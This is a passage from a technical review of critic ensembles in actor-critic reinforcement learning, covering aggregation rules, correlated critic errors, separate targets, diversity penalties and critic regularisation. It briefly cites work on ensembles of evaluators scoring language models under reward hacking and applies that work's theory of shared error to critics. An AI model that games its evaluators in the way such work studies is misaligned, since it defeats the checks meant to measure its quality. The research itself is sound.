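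### The minimum as an uncertainty penalty

For two critics, the minimum is already a penalty on disagreement. Both estimates lie the same distance from their mean, and that distance is their population standard deviation $\sigma$, so

$$\min(Q_1,Q_2)=\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}-\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}=\mu-\sigma.$$

Estimates of 290 and 310, for example, have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 10, so their minimum is one standard deviation below the mean. Clipped double Q-learning therefore subtracts more from the mean the more the critics disagree, and nothing when they agree. As a result, a policy trained on the minimum prefers states where the estimates are reliable, which Fujimoto and colleagues regard as a side benefit.

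A more general rule sets the combined estimate to the mean plus $\kappa$ times a measure of spread. The estimate is pessimistic when $\kappa$ is negative and optimistic when it is positive (UACER uses an optimistic rule against its trained adversary). *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) measures the spread by $\delta$, the average gap between pairs of critics. With two critics, subtracting half of $\delta$ from the mean gives the minimum. Unlike the usual sample standard deviation, $\delta$ has the same expected value for any number of critics, so adding critics does not change the strength of the penalty.

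The same identity applies to REDQ with $M=2$, which uses the lower estimate from a random pair of critics. The lower estimate equals the pair's mean minus half its gap. Its average over all pairs is $\mu-\tfrac12\delta$, where $\mu$ is the ensemble mean and $\delta$ is the mean gap. REDQ therefore adds the mean gap with a fixed coefficient of −½, plus noise from the choice of pair.

Cetin and Celiktutan argue that no fixed multiple can be right. In ten runs of each of two simple SAC variants, they found that the bias varied between tasks, stages of training and even runs that differed only in random seed. Their method adjusts the multiple during training. It compares the target, which depends on an action the policy chose, with the critic's estimate for the action stored in the buffer. The policy did not select stored actions by their current estimates, so they assume those estimates are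 unbiased on average. If the targets are higher, the method increases the penalty. On the humanoid, their agent was more than nine times faster than SAC to reach a score of 5,000. They concede that the assumption may fail, because biased targets eventually bias the estimates for stored actions too.

Werge and colleagues' Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation (AEA) also uses $\mu+\kappa\delta$, but learns separate values of $\kappa$ for the critics' target and the actor. At each step, it compares the target with the actor's combined estimate on a batch of transitions. If the target is higher for most of them, AEA makes the target more pessimistic and the actor's estimate more optimistic. If the target is lower for most of them, it does the reverse.

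Werge and colleagues theoretically compare this rule with REDQ's. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the lower of two estimates has a variance of about $0.68\sigma^2$ regardless of the ensemble's size, while the variance of AEA's target shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. But they acknowledge that a shared replay buffer correlates the errors. Their convergence proof applies even more narrowly. For ten critics and a discount factor of 0.99, it requires the target's multiple to be less than 0.01 from zero, whereas the algorithm starts at −0.8.

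Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the minimum instead of the mean:

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\min_i Q_i(s',a')-\alpha\,\sigma(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the penalty's strength, not SAC's temperature. They present this as caution that adapts to disagreement between critics, unlike the fixed pessimism of a minimum. For two critics the difference is slight, because the minimum already subtracts one standard deviation from the mean and the new rule subtracts $1+\alpha$ standard deviations.

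Suppose five critics value the walker's next action at 280, 295, 300, 305 and 320. The rules then give the following estimates.

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 300 |
| Drop the highest and average the rest (TQC with one atom per critic) | 295 |
| Lower of a random pair, on average (REDQ's target) | 291 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 287 |
| Mean minus 0.8 times the average gap (AEA's target at the start) | 286 |
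| Minimum of all five (Maxmin Q-learning) | 280 |
| Minimum minus 0.2 standard deviations (Soffair and Katz) | 277 |

### Results for ensemble size and rule

Kuznetsov and colleagues tested whether SAC could match TQC by taking the minimum over more critics. They varied the number of critics with both standard and larger networks, and no setting improved on SAC's published results. In TQC, however, a single network was consistently worse than an ensemble, and the gains levelled off at about three networks. More critics seem to help when adding them does not also make the combined estimate more pessimistic.

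Werge and colleagues compared AEA with REDQ on 14 simulated robot tasks, using ten critics, 20 updates per step, 300,000 steps and ten runs per task. AEA scored higher on ten tasks by the average of the middle half of the results, and on twelve by the ordinary average. Most differences were modest, such as 856 against 847 for a running quadruped, but in a task where a hopper has to stand still, AEA scored 935 and REDQ 109. On the walker, REDQ was slightly ahead of AEA, and a method with only two critics that estimate return distributions beat both.

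The advantage did not carry over to small ensembles. With two critics and one update per step, REDQ scored higher on nine tasks, AEA on four, and they tied on one. Two critics provide only one gap for judging disagreement, and fewer updates leave less bias to correct.

Soffair and Katz added their penalty to TD3 and SAC on six tasks, with five runs each and four values of α. With TD3 they report average gains of 9% to 18.5%, the largest at α = 0.2. Most of that gain comes from two robots on which ordinary TD3 was erratic. On Ant, TD3 averaged 3,800 with a standard deviation of 4,100, and the penalty raised the average to 6,400 and cut the deviation to 520. The penalty may therefore mainly prevent failed runs, but five runs are a small sample for estimating how often runs fail. They also scored each run by its best result, so the scores don't show whether performance later collapsed.

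Their SAC figures are harder to interpret. They report average gains of 14% to 18.8%, but the mean scores they list for the six tasks imply a gain of about 11% at α = 0.2 and a loss of about 6% at α = 1, where the score on Ant fell from 6,300 to 3,600.

They also tested fixed datasets with TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that rewards the actor for imitating the recorded actions. The penalty that gave the largest average gain depended on the data: α = 1 for data from untrained agents (11.8%), α = 0.1 for data from partly trained agents (4.3%) and α = 0.5 for expert data (6.5%). A strong penalty plausibly helps with data from untrained agents because good actions are scarce there, but the best penalty did not fall steadily as the data improved.

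### Too much pessimism

Werge and colleagues also ran SAC with the minimum over all ten critics, and it failed on most of the 14 tasks. It scored 1 on Ant, where AEA scored 4,744, and 2 on a humanoid walking task, where AEA scored 484. But it nearly matched the other methods on a different simulated humanoid, with 5,341 against AEA's 5,376. The complexity of the robot evidently doesn't determine how many critics the minimum can include before learning fails.

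Bootstrapping makes such failures severe because it accumulates errors across steps. If errors range from −10 to 10 and the search amounts to a choice between two actions, taking the minimum of ten critics gives an estimate 7.3 too low at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end to the episode, this adds up to an underestimate of more than 700, for a walker whose true value is about 300. As with overestimation, this is a bad case that assumes the same error everywhere. If a robot's episodes end when it falls, a fall has a future value of exactly zero, so once the estimates for continuing to walk become negative enough, falling has the higher estimated value.

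Milder pessimism does harm by discouraging exploration. Critics usually disagree most about unfamiliar actions, so a penalty on disagreement steers the agent away from the actions it has most to learn about.

Lan and colleagues used a small task to show that pessimism can help or hurt. In the starting state the agent can go right, which ends the episode with no reward, or left, to a state with eight actions whose rewards are random. When those rewards averaged 0.1, going left was correct. Ordinary Q-learning, which overestimates, learned this fastest, while Double Q-learning underestimated so much that it settled on a poorer policy. When the rewards averaged −0.1, going right was correct and the order reversed, with Double Q-learning learning fastest. Maxmin Q-learning with two to eight critics made progress towards the best policy in both versions. The best amount of pessimism depends on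 whether the uncertain part of a task is also the valuable part, which the agent can't know in advance.

### Different pessimism for the target and the actor

Bootstrapping spreads an error in the target to other states, whereas an agent can often correct an error in the actor's objective by trying the action. This is a reason to use more cautious value estimates in the target than in the actor's objective.

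A conservative target already lowers the critics' value estimates, so a second penalty in the actor's objective counts the same uncertainty twice. Kuznetsov and colleagues give this reason for training TQC's actor on the mean of all the atoms. Soffair and Katz also use the plain average for the actor.

Taking the mean also reduces the error in the slope of the combined estimate, which the actor follows. Under a minimum, the actor follows the slope of whichever critic is lowest at that point, including that critic's errors. Under a mean of ten critics with independent errors, the error in the slope is about a third as large as a single critic's. This leaves the actor less error to exploit without discouraging it from uncertain actions.

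The runs by Werge and colleagues with two critics allow a fairly direct comparison of the mean and the minimum. With two critics and one update per step, REDQ as Chen and colleagues define it differs from SAC only in that its actor maximises the mean instead of the minimum. By the average of the middle half of the results, the mean did better on nine of the 14 tasks and the minimum on five. The mean scored 242 against 80 on one hopping task, but 2,254 against 3,458 on another. Maximising the mean seems a reasonable default but not a safe choice for every task.

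AEA learned a cautious target and a less cautious actor, but this is weaker evidence that the two need separate treatment than Werge and colleagues take it to be. The same comparison moves their multiples in opposite directions at every step, so the actor must become more optimistic whenever the target becomes more pessimistic. The multiples also start apart, at −0.8 and 0.

A less cautious actor is harder to justify when the dataset is fixed, because an optimistic actor gains no information from its mistakes. TD3+BC can use a plain average for its actor partly because its imitation term keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

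### Computing cost

The computation needed to train critics grows in proportion to their number and the update ratio. SAC normally makes two critic updates for each environment step. REDQ makes 200 (20 for each of ten critics), although a graphics processor can run many of them in parallel. The aggregation rule adds almost no computation. With ten critics, AEA computes 45 pairwise gaps per sample, while one pass through a network takes millions of operations. Soffair and Katz measured training times within about 3% of the original algorithm's in all but one of twelve comparisons.

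Kuznetsov and colleagues timed 1,000 environment steps of walker training on one graphics processor. SAC took 9.5 seconds, SAC with larger critics 13.9, TQC with two critics 14.1 and TQC with five 32.4. Larger networks therefore account for part of the extra time TQC takes over SAC, and going from two critics to five accounts for most of the rest. TQC's gains level off at about three critics, so the fourth and fifth may not be worth the extra time.

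Whether a large ensemble is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to collect experience. In a fast simulator, an agent with two critics can practise for longer instead. On a physical robot, each step takes real time and each fall may cause damage, so the extra computation for 200 critic updates per step can be a minor burden by comparison. REDQ also compares well with the main alternative for saving experience, which is to learn a model of the environment and practise inside it. Chen and colleagues found that MBPO, a leading method of that kind, took about 75% longer to run than REDQ and learned no faster overall.

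## Shared errors: what disagreement between critics cannot show

Extra critics improve an estimate only to the extent that their errors differ. If ten critics all overestimate the value of a violent forward lean by 30, their mean and minimum are both 30 too high, and their disagreement is zero. Critics in an ensemble usually learn from the same data and targets, so they are likely to share some error, and no aggregation rule can detect it.

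### Counting correlated critics

Write the error of critic $i$ for a given state and action as $e_i=c+u_i$, where $c$ is the shared error and $u_i$ is the critic's individual error. Assume that all these terms average zero over the actions a search might consider, that they are independent of one another, and that every critic's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation $\rho$ between two critics' errors is then the shared fraction of the variance, so $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each $u_i$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging $N$ critics leaves $c$ untouched and divides the individual variance by $N$:

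$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}=\sigma^2\left(\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\rho\right).$$

Independent critics would give $\sigma^2/N$. The effective number of critics is the number of independent ones that would do equally well:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

When the correlation $\rho$ between critics' errors is 0.5, ten critics count as about 1.8 independent critics, and a hundred count as 1.98. The count can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many critics are added. This limit is 2 at a correlation of 0.5 and only about 1.1 at 0.9.

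The formula has long been used in survey statistics. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses it in a theory of ensembles whose members score language models' answers. In one of the paper's audits, four evaluators counted as about 1.5. Much of the theory applies to any group of networks that estimate the same quantity, including critics.

### What disagreement measures

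A shared error moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the distances between them. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected squared disagreement is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{N-1}{N}(1-\rho),$$

which falls as $\rho$ rises, while the variance of the mean error grows. For ten critics that each have a typical error of 10, the two move in opposite directions:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of critics | Typical error of the mean | Typical disagreement |
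|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

The ensemble whose critics disagree least has the largest error. More disagreement indicates more error if the correlation between the critics' errors is the same across actions, but an agent cannot check whether it is.

The minimum has the same weakness. It lies below the mean by a gap that noise common to all critics doesn't widen, as *RE-SAC* (2026), a study of bus fleet control, points out. For normally distributed errors, the gap with ten critics averages 1.5 standard deviations of the individual error. At a correlation of 0.9 that is about 4.9, while a typical shared error is 9.5, so when the shared error is positive the minimum often remains too high. Adding critics widens the gap slowly. According to *UNIQ* (2026), it grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, and going from ten critics to 500 only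 doubles it.

Disagreement between critics shows how much a value estimate depends on chance differences in training. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the gap between two critics early in a run with the spread of value estimates across ten separate runs. Over 18 simulated control tasks, the gap predicted the spread well ($R^2=0.77$). But an error that every run would make does not show up in either measure. *BCPPO* (2026), which uses critics to predict safety costs, treats disagreement as a reason for caution but warns that limited data or unstable training can cause it even when the action is safe.

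Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be recovered from the critics' outputs alone. If any function $h(s,a)$ that averages zero over the actions is added to the true values and subtracted from every critic's error, the outputs don't change. If five critics all value a lean at about 310, it may be worth 310, or it may be worth 280 with a shared error of 30. Every statistic computed from their outputs is identical in the two cases. Telling them apart takes outside evidence or an assumption about the form of the error.

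For critics, the outside evidence comes from rollouts, whose returns are noisy. If a robot is unlucky and a rollout's return is 20 below its expected value, all ten critics appear to be 20 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, independent noise in a reference looks exactly like an error that all members share. To remove its effect, they compute the errors against two references with independent noise and take the covariance between the two sets of errors. In their simulations, this stayed within 0.002 of the true variance, 0.625, whereas using a single reference inflated the estimate by the full variance of that reference's noise. With critics, the two references could be separate rollouts from the same state and action, which are easy to get in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

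### How far a search can exploit the shared part

Averaging critics increases the proportion of the remaining error that they share. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half the variance of a single critic's error is shared. In the mean of ten critics, the shared fraction is 50/55, or 91%. The errors an actor exploits by maximizing this mean are therefore mostly ones that all the critics make.

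Afrin and Shihab bound the damage for a simple search that samples $K$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. They assume that the mean errors $z_1,\dots,z_K$ have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $\lambda>0$, the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all the exponentials, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k z_k\Big]\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big]\;\le\;\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

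The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. This bounds the expected overstatement of the chosen candidate, apart from any offset that all candidates share. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best candidate in the sample, is at most twice this bound.

For ten critics with typical errors of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is 55, and the bound for a search over 100 actions is 22.5. An unlimited number of such critics would lower the bound only to 21.5, while ten independent critics would lower it to 9.6. With the original ten critics, searching 10,000 actions instead of 100 raises the bound only from 22.5 to 31.8.

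The simulations covered 120 combinations of ensemble size (one to eight), correlation (0 to 0.9) and number of candidates (2 to 32), with 50,000 trials each and normally distributed errors. No average exceeded its bound. The overstatement reached at most 56% of its bound and the loss of quality at most 12% of its own, so the bound on quality loss is very loose. Because the simulated errors satisfied the theory's assumptions by construction, these results are a check on the mathematics but provide little evidence about real networks.

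### From fixed evaluators to bootstrapped critics

As with language-model evaluators, critics' errors can be split into shared and individual parts, and the shared part cannot be recovered. Both results carry over because they depend on algebra alone. Calibration is easier for critics, because those trained on the same reward already estimate the same number, whereas language-model evaluators may use different scales.

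The search bound applies much less well to critics. It uses a single $v$ for all candidates, but critics' errors are far larger for actions missing from the data. It also leaves out any error that is the same for every candidate, and bootstrapping can carry such an error into the values one step earlier, where it can be exploited.

A more basic obstacle is that an actor searches by gradient ascent. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that learn from earlier scores, provided that each new candidate's error still averages zero given everything the search has seen. Gradient ascent breaks this condition because it follows the slope of the estimate, which is partly error. For this reason, they exclude policies that keep changing along with their evaluators. Their bound also covers only one selection, whereas bootstrapping accumulates the overestimation from many. The theory therefore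 indicates that shared variance matters far more than the number of critics in actor-critic training, but it does not predict how large the overestimation will be.

Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, give a related warning for actor-critic training itself, that disagreement between two critics misses any fluctuation they share. Their method samples several next actions and uses a promising one to raise the target. Two critics, the selectors, rank the actions, and the method narrows its choice only when the gap between the actions' scores exceeds an uncertainty margin. This margin is based on the selectors' disagreement but has a fixed minimum, so two critics that happen to agree aren't treated as certain. A third critic with its own weights then values the chosen action, and the method caps this value at the selectors' mean.

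Neither safeguard fully protects against shared errors. The fixed minimum covers them only up to a size chosen in advance. The case for the third critic rests partly on a toy experiment in which the selectors overrate actions near 0.55 and the third critic overrates actions near −0.55. Valuing the chosen action with the third critic kept the accumulated bias near zero, but the experimenters had deliberately given the critics errors in different places. In the full algorithm, all three critics learn from the same target and can learn the same errors. CARE-VI had the highest average return in all twelve combinations of three algorithms and four robots, with three runs each (5,316 against 4,846 for SAC on the walker). Removing the third critic's role lowered the return by 4.3% on average. Zou and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from reducing shared error.

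### Why critics make the same mistakes

Critics usually share four things that push their errors in the same direction. They learn from the same buffer, so a run of lucky transitions skews the estimates of all of them, and none has data on an action missing from the buffer. They have the same architecture and tend to extrapolate in similar ways. They often fit the same target, and if that target is 10 too high, every critic that fits it well is 10 too high. Finally, a single actor chooses the actions that enter the buffer and the next actions used in the targets.

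*Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) notes that critics can't be fully independent if they are to benefit from each other's estimates, because each must then influence the others' targets. *SPQR* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes random starting weights as the main source of variety among critics.

Different starting weights may not keep networks different for long. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, trained two networks of different widths to fit a sine wave, with different starting weights, batch sizes and learning rates. On an index that compares network activations, the similarity of their outputs rose from 0% before training to 98% after. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since two networks that both learn the right curve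 must have similar outputs. In a second experiment, closer to the problem of critic ensembles, they trained a Maxmin Q-learning agent with two networks on a simple catching game and compared the networks' internal activations during training. The average return was lower at two checkpoints with high similarity than at two with lower similarity. Four checkpoints from one agent are not enough to tell whether similarity reduced the return or the reverse.

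### Separate targets

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that shared targets are a flaw in most pessimistic ensembles and can even make them optimistic. They compare two ways of learning values for a fixed policy from a fixed dataset. With shared targets, every critic learns from the ensemble's mean minus one standard deviation. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, and the method subtracts the standard deviation only at the end.

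They analyse infinitely wide networks, for which a matrix $C$ gives the estimates at the next states and actions as weighted sums of the targets in the data. Let $d$ be the vector of differences that the random starting weights cause between critics, and let $B=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$ carry those differences through repeated bootstrapping. After many updates, the amounts subtracted from the mean are

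$$\text{independent: }\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\,d)^2\big]},\qquad\qquad \text{shared: }\ B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]},$$

with squares and roots applied to each entry. The first can never be negative. The second can, because some entries of $B$ may be negative. (Extend a straight line through two points to the right, and raising the left-hand point lowers the extension.) If one row of $B$ is (1, −0.5) and the two differences have standard deviations of 1 and 4, the shared rule subtracts 1 − 2 = −1, which is a bonus for uncertainty. With independent differences, the other rule subtracts $\sqrt{1+4}\approx2.2$.

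In 1,000 random toy problems with linear critics, 221 runs produced such a bonus for at least one state-action pair. Those problems had 25 transitions and 60 input dimensions, so the result shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in practice.

Ghasemipour and colleagues' algorithm, MSG, trains each critic on its own target and trains the actor on the critics' mean estimate minus four or eight standard deviations. They tested it on mazes that a four-legged robot must learn to cross from recorded runs, with a reward only at the goal. On the two versions of the largest maze, MSG with 64 critics scored 73 and 71 out of 100, against 40 and 48 for IQL, a strong earlier method that never evaluates actions outside the data. MSG with four critics scored 47 and 58. When the researchers changed two lines of code so that the critics shared a pessimistic target, the agents failed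 completely in the mazes, whether they had four critics or 64.

MSG's advantage depended on the task. On easier datasets of hopping, running and walking robots, four critics with a shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum got significantly worse on seven of the twelve datasets, while MSG's results didn't change.

Independent targets remove only one of the four sources of shared error, and they let each critic bootstrap from its own overestimates. MSG's best settings on five of the six robot mazes also included a value penalty on actions absent from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found such a penalty necessary when the data came only from experts, because critics trained without examples of poor actions can't predict the values of those actions, even if the critics are trained independently.

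### Different networks and different data

Training a separate network for each critic is slow. With 64 networks, MSG trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single critic, while a version in which all critics shared every layer but the last ran at 88% of the single-critic speed. This shared version and two other designs that need less computation matched earlier methods on the easier datasets but failed in the mazes under most settings. Critics that share hidden layers also share those layers' errors, which probably explains part of the failure.

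Other methods train the critics to differ. *Decorrelated Double Q-learning* (2020) adds a loss term that lowers the correlation between two critics' outputs. SPQR, by Lee and colleagues, uses random matrix theory to push an ensemble towards the statistical pattern that independent critics would produce. It outperformed its baselines both online and on fixed datasets. UACER, by Wu and colleagues, instead varies the critics' architectures as well as their starting weights, but its critics still share one target.

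Sheikh and Bölöni tried five penalties that make the overall size of the weights differ between networks, four of them borrowed from measures of income inequality. In tests on three small video games, the best penalty for each game made learning faster and steadier in one game, at least doubled the return in another and raised it by at least 50% in the third. These comparisons favour the penalties, because the best one for each game was chosen after the results were known. The size of the weights is also a poor guide to what a network computes. In a common type of network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights changes the overall size but none of the outputs.

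One could also give each critic its own actor, so that the critics don't all depend on one actor and the data it collects. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, studied ensembles of this kind, whose agents act in turn and pool their experience, and found that the individual agents often performed significantly worse than an agent trained alone. Each agent had generated only a small part of the data it learned from, and agents learn inefficiently from other agents' actions. Neither a larger buffer nor a smaller ensemble reliably solved the problem without giving up the benefits of the ensemble.

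### Penalties on aligned slopes

In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) began by adding critics to SAC. Their SAC-N takes the minimum over $N$ critics in both the target and the actor's objective, and is trained on fixed datasets. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, it averaged 84.5 over 18 datasets of running, hopping and walking robots. Ordinary SAC averaged 16.2, and CQL, the leading value-penalty method, averaged 73.7. Pessimism heavy enough to ruin an agent that has to explore can evidently work well for one that learns only from fixed data.

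The number of critics needed varied widely. Ten were enough for the running robot and usually 20 for the walker, but the hopper needed 200 to 500. An and colleagues traced this to the critics' slopes. Suppose that all the critics agree on a recorded action $a$, and the actor considers moving a distance $k$ in direction $w$. To a first approximation, their disagreement about the new action is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big)\approx k^2\,w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\,w.$$

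If every critic has the same slope along $w$, moving along $w$ does not change how much they disagree. Suppose ankle torque has no effect on the return, but all ten critics have a slope of 20 per unit of torque. Increasing the torque by 0.5 then raises every estimate, and so their minimum, by 10. On the hopper data, performance was worst when the slopes were most closely aligned.

Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a penalty on this alignment to the critics' loss. It scales each critic's gradient with respect to the action to length one, and then averages over recorded actions the quantity

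$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\big\langle\nabla_aQ_i(s,a),\,\nabla_aQ_j(s,a)\big\rangle,$$

multiplied by a weight $\eta$. The inner product is 1 for parallel slopes and −1 for opposite ones. EDAC averaged 85.2, slightly above SAC-N, with far fewer critics: 50 for the hopper and ten for the walker. On one hopper dataset, training took 31 seconds per 1,000 updates instead of 44 with 500 critics, and used 1.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 5.1.

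With 50 critics, the penalty was essential on data from a partly trained policy, where the hopper scored 7.3 with $\eta=0$ and 101.6 with $\eta=1$. But too large a penalty did harm. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 5 cut the score from 101 to 21 on a replay buffer from a partly trained agent, and any positive weight was worse than none on data from random actions. This is probably because the penalty shrinks the slope the critics share, whether that slope is an error or a real direction of improvement. An agent learning from random data needs these shared slopes because it has to move far from the recorded actions.

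Rewarding the critics for disagreeing did not work. On expert walker data, An and colleagues replaced EDAC's slope penalty with a bonus for the variance of the estimates, and the return fell from 5,236 to 511 or less. With the strongest bonus, the critics' typical disagreement was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, so taking the minimum estimate penalised both. With EDAC, the figures were 1.2 and 10.5. A useful diversity method has to make the critics disagree about unfamiliar actions but still agree where they have data.

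EDAC's critics still share a target, and these tests did not include the mazes in which shared targets failed. The two groups' results for the shared minimum also seem to conflict, since using 64 critics worsened performance in Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests on datasets of the same three robots. But the researchers who used SAC-N chose the ensemble size separately for each dataset, and 64 is several times the number they chose for the running robot and for most of the walker data.

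Later work has accepted this explanation but questioned the diversity penalty. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the penalty to agents that choose from a list of actions, by comparing differences in value between actions instead of gradients. In *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) found that EDAC took about as long as SAC-N to reach its final scores because it needed more updates. They dropped the diversity penalty, raised the number of transitions per update from 256 to 10,000 and increased the learning rate to match. With at most 50 critics, this version averaged 93.4 on nine datasets, the same as EDAC, and trained three to four times faster on average.

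They also ran SAC-N with ordinary batches for ten million updates instead of one million. Its critics' disagreement about random actions, relative to recorded ones, eventually reached the same level as with large batches. SAC-N therefore seemed to need hundreds of critics, or a diversity penalty, partly because it had not been trained for long enough. Even 50 critics may be more than these tasks require, since *UNIQ* reports that ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with two critics and layer normalisation, can match or exceed EDAC.

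## Regularising critics: a substitute for an ensemble or a complement to it

*UNIQ* reports that ReBRAC, which uses two critics with layer normalisation, can match an ensemble of fifty. Constraining each critic, which researchers call regularisation, may therefore provide much of the benefit of adding more critics. However, researchers use the term for several different things, which accounts for some of the apparent contradictions in their results.

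### What "critic regularisation" means

In machine learning, regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Network regularisation limits a critic's weights or internal activations, regardless of which actions are good or familiar. A value penalty instead adds a term to the loss that lowers the critic's estimates for certain actions, usually those missing from the data.

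Nauman and colleagues use "critic regularization" for neither of these. They mean pessimistic aggregation, such as clipped double Q-learning. When they report that critic regularisation lowers performance, the finding concerns the minimum of two critics. It doesn't concern layer normalisation, even though they apply layer normalisation only to the critic. (Some authors also use the word for penalties on how critics relate to one another. EDAC's penalty pushes the critics' slopes apart, while a consistency penalty that Wu, Zhang and colleagues use in adversarial training draws critics together.)

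The difference between regularising critics and aggregating them matters most when the critics share an error, which no aggregation rule can detect. A constraint on each critic separately does not depend on disagreement between critics, so it can in principle lower all the estimates at once.

### How each constraint limits exploitation

Layer normalisation rescales the activations of a hidden layer. For a layer with $d$ units, it subtracts the mean of the $d$ activations and divides by their standard deviation. The squares of the results add up to $d$, so the vector of activations has length $\sqrt d$ for every state and action. Most critics then set the negative entries to zero, which can only shorten the vector, and an output layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$ turns it into the estimate. Therefore

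$$|Q(s,a)|\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert\sqrt d+|b|.$$

With layer normalisation, 256 units and an output weight vector of length 20, for example, no estimate can exceed 320, leaving the bias aside. An ordinary network has no such limit, because its output continues in a straight line far from the data. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, credit earlier work with showing that layer normalisation can limit extrapolation while an agent learns from fixed data and still let it explore afterwards.

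The ceiling applies to actions the robot has never tried, but it doesn't make their estimates accurate. If steady walking is worth 300, a bad lean can't receive an estimate of 3,000, but it can still receive 315, which is enough for the actor to prefer it. Training can also raise the ceiling by lengthening $w$ or, in common implementations, by increasing the learned factors that multiply the normalised activations.

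Spectral normalisation limits how steeply the critic's estimate can change, rather than how large it can be. It divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. When every layer has a limit of this kind, the critic's estimate can change by at most some constant $L$ per unit of distance between actions. If the critic is right at a recorded action and the true value changes by at most $L^*$ per unit, the error at a distance $k$ from that action is at most $(L+L^*)k$. With both constants at 20, the critic can overestimate the value of an action 0.1 away by at most 4.

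A strict limit on the critic's slope rules out a narrow false peak close to the data, but a broad one can still form further away. The limit also distorts values that really change sharply, such as when a slightly larger torque makes the robot fall. In practice the guarantee is usually looser. For example, Nauman and colleagues normalise only the last hidden layer, which does not set a fixed limit on the slope of the whole critic.

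Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every update. This favours smaller, smoother outputs, but Hussing and colleagues point out that it pulls weights down everywhere, even where the data support higher values.

Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units on each pass through the network. Each selection gives a slightly different critic, so one network behaves like a large ensemble whose members share nearly all their weights. DroQ, a variant of REDQ, replaces the large ensemble with a few dropout critics. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026) credit DroQ with making critics more stable at high update ratios.

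Critics that share weights are likely to share errors. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dropout could reveal unfamiliar actions in a very simple task, in which an agent moves along a line towards zero. The study ran a Q-network 20 times for each state and action, with a dropout rate of 10%, and measured the spread of its outputs. The spread didn't reliably separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. Neither did disagreement among five separately trained prediction models, so the problem isn't limited to dropout.

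The best-known value penalty is conservative Q-learning, or CQL. In a simple version, it adds one term to the usual critic loss:

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]+\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;\tilde a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\phi(s,\tilde a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The term in large brackets is the average estimate for the actor's proposed actions minus the average for recorded actions, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the estimates average 340 for the proposed actions and 300 for the recorded ones, training lowers the first average and raises the second. When the policy proposes the same actions as the data, the two averages cancel.

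CQL's squared-error term constrains the value estimates for recorded actions, but no similar term constrains those for actions missing from the data. The penalty can therefore keep lowering the estimates for missing actions after the overestimation has gone. Wang and colleagues also object that CQL treats all unseen actions alike, and so may suppress some that would be better than the recorded ones.

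### Sixty-four versions of soft actor-critic

Nauman and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these methods. They chose three methods from each of three families and tested SAC with every combination of one method or none from each family, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions.

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic aggregation | Clipped double Q-learning; TOP, which switches a penalty on disagreement on or off according to the rewards of recent episodes; GPL, the adjustable penalty of Cetin and Celiktutan |
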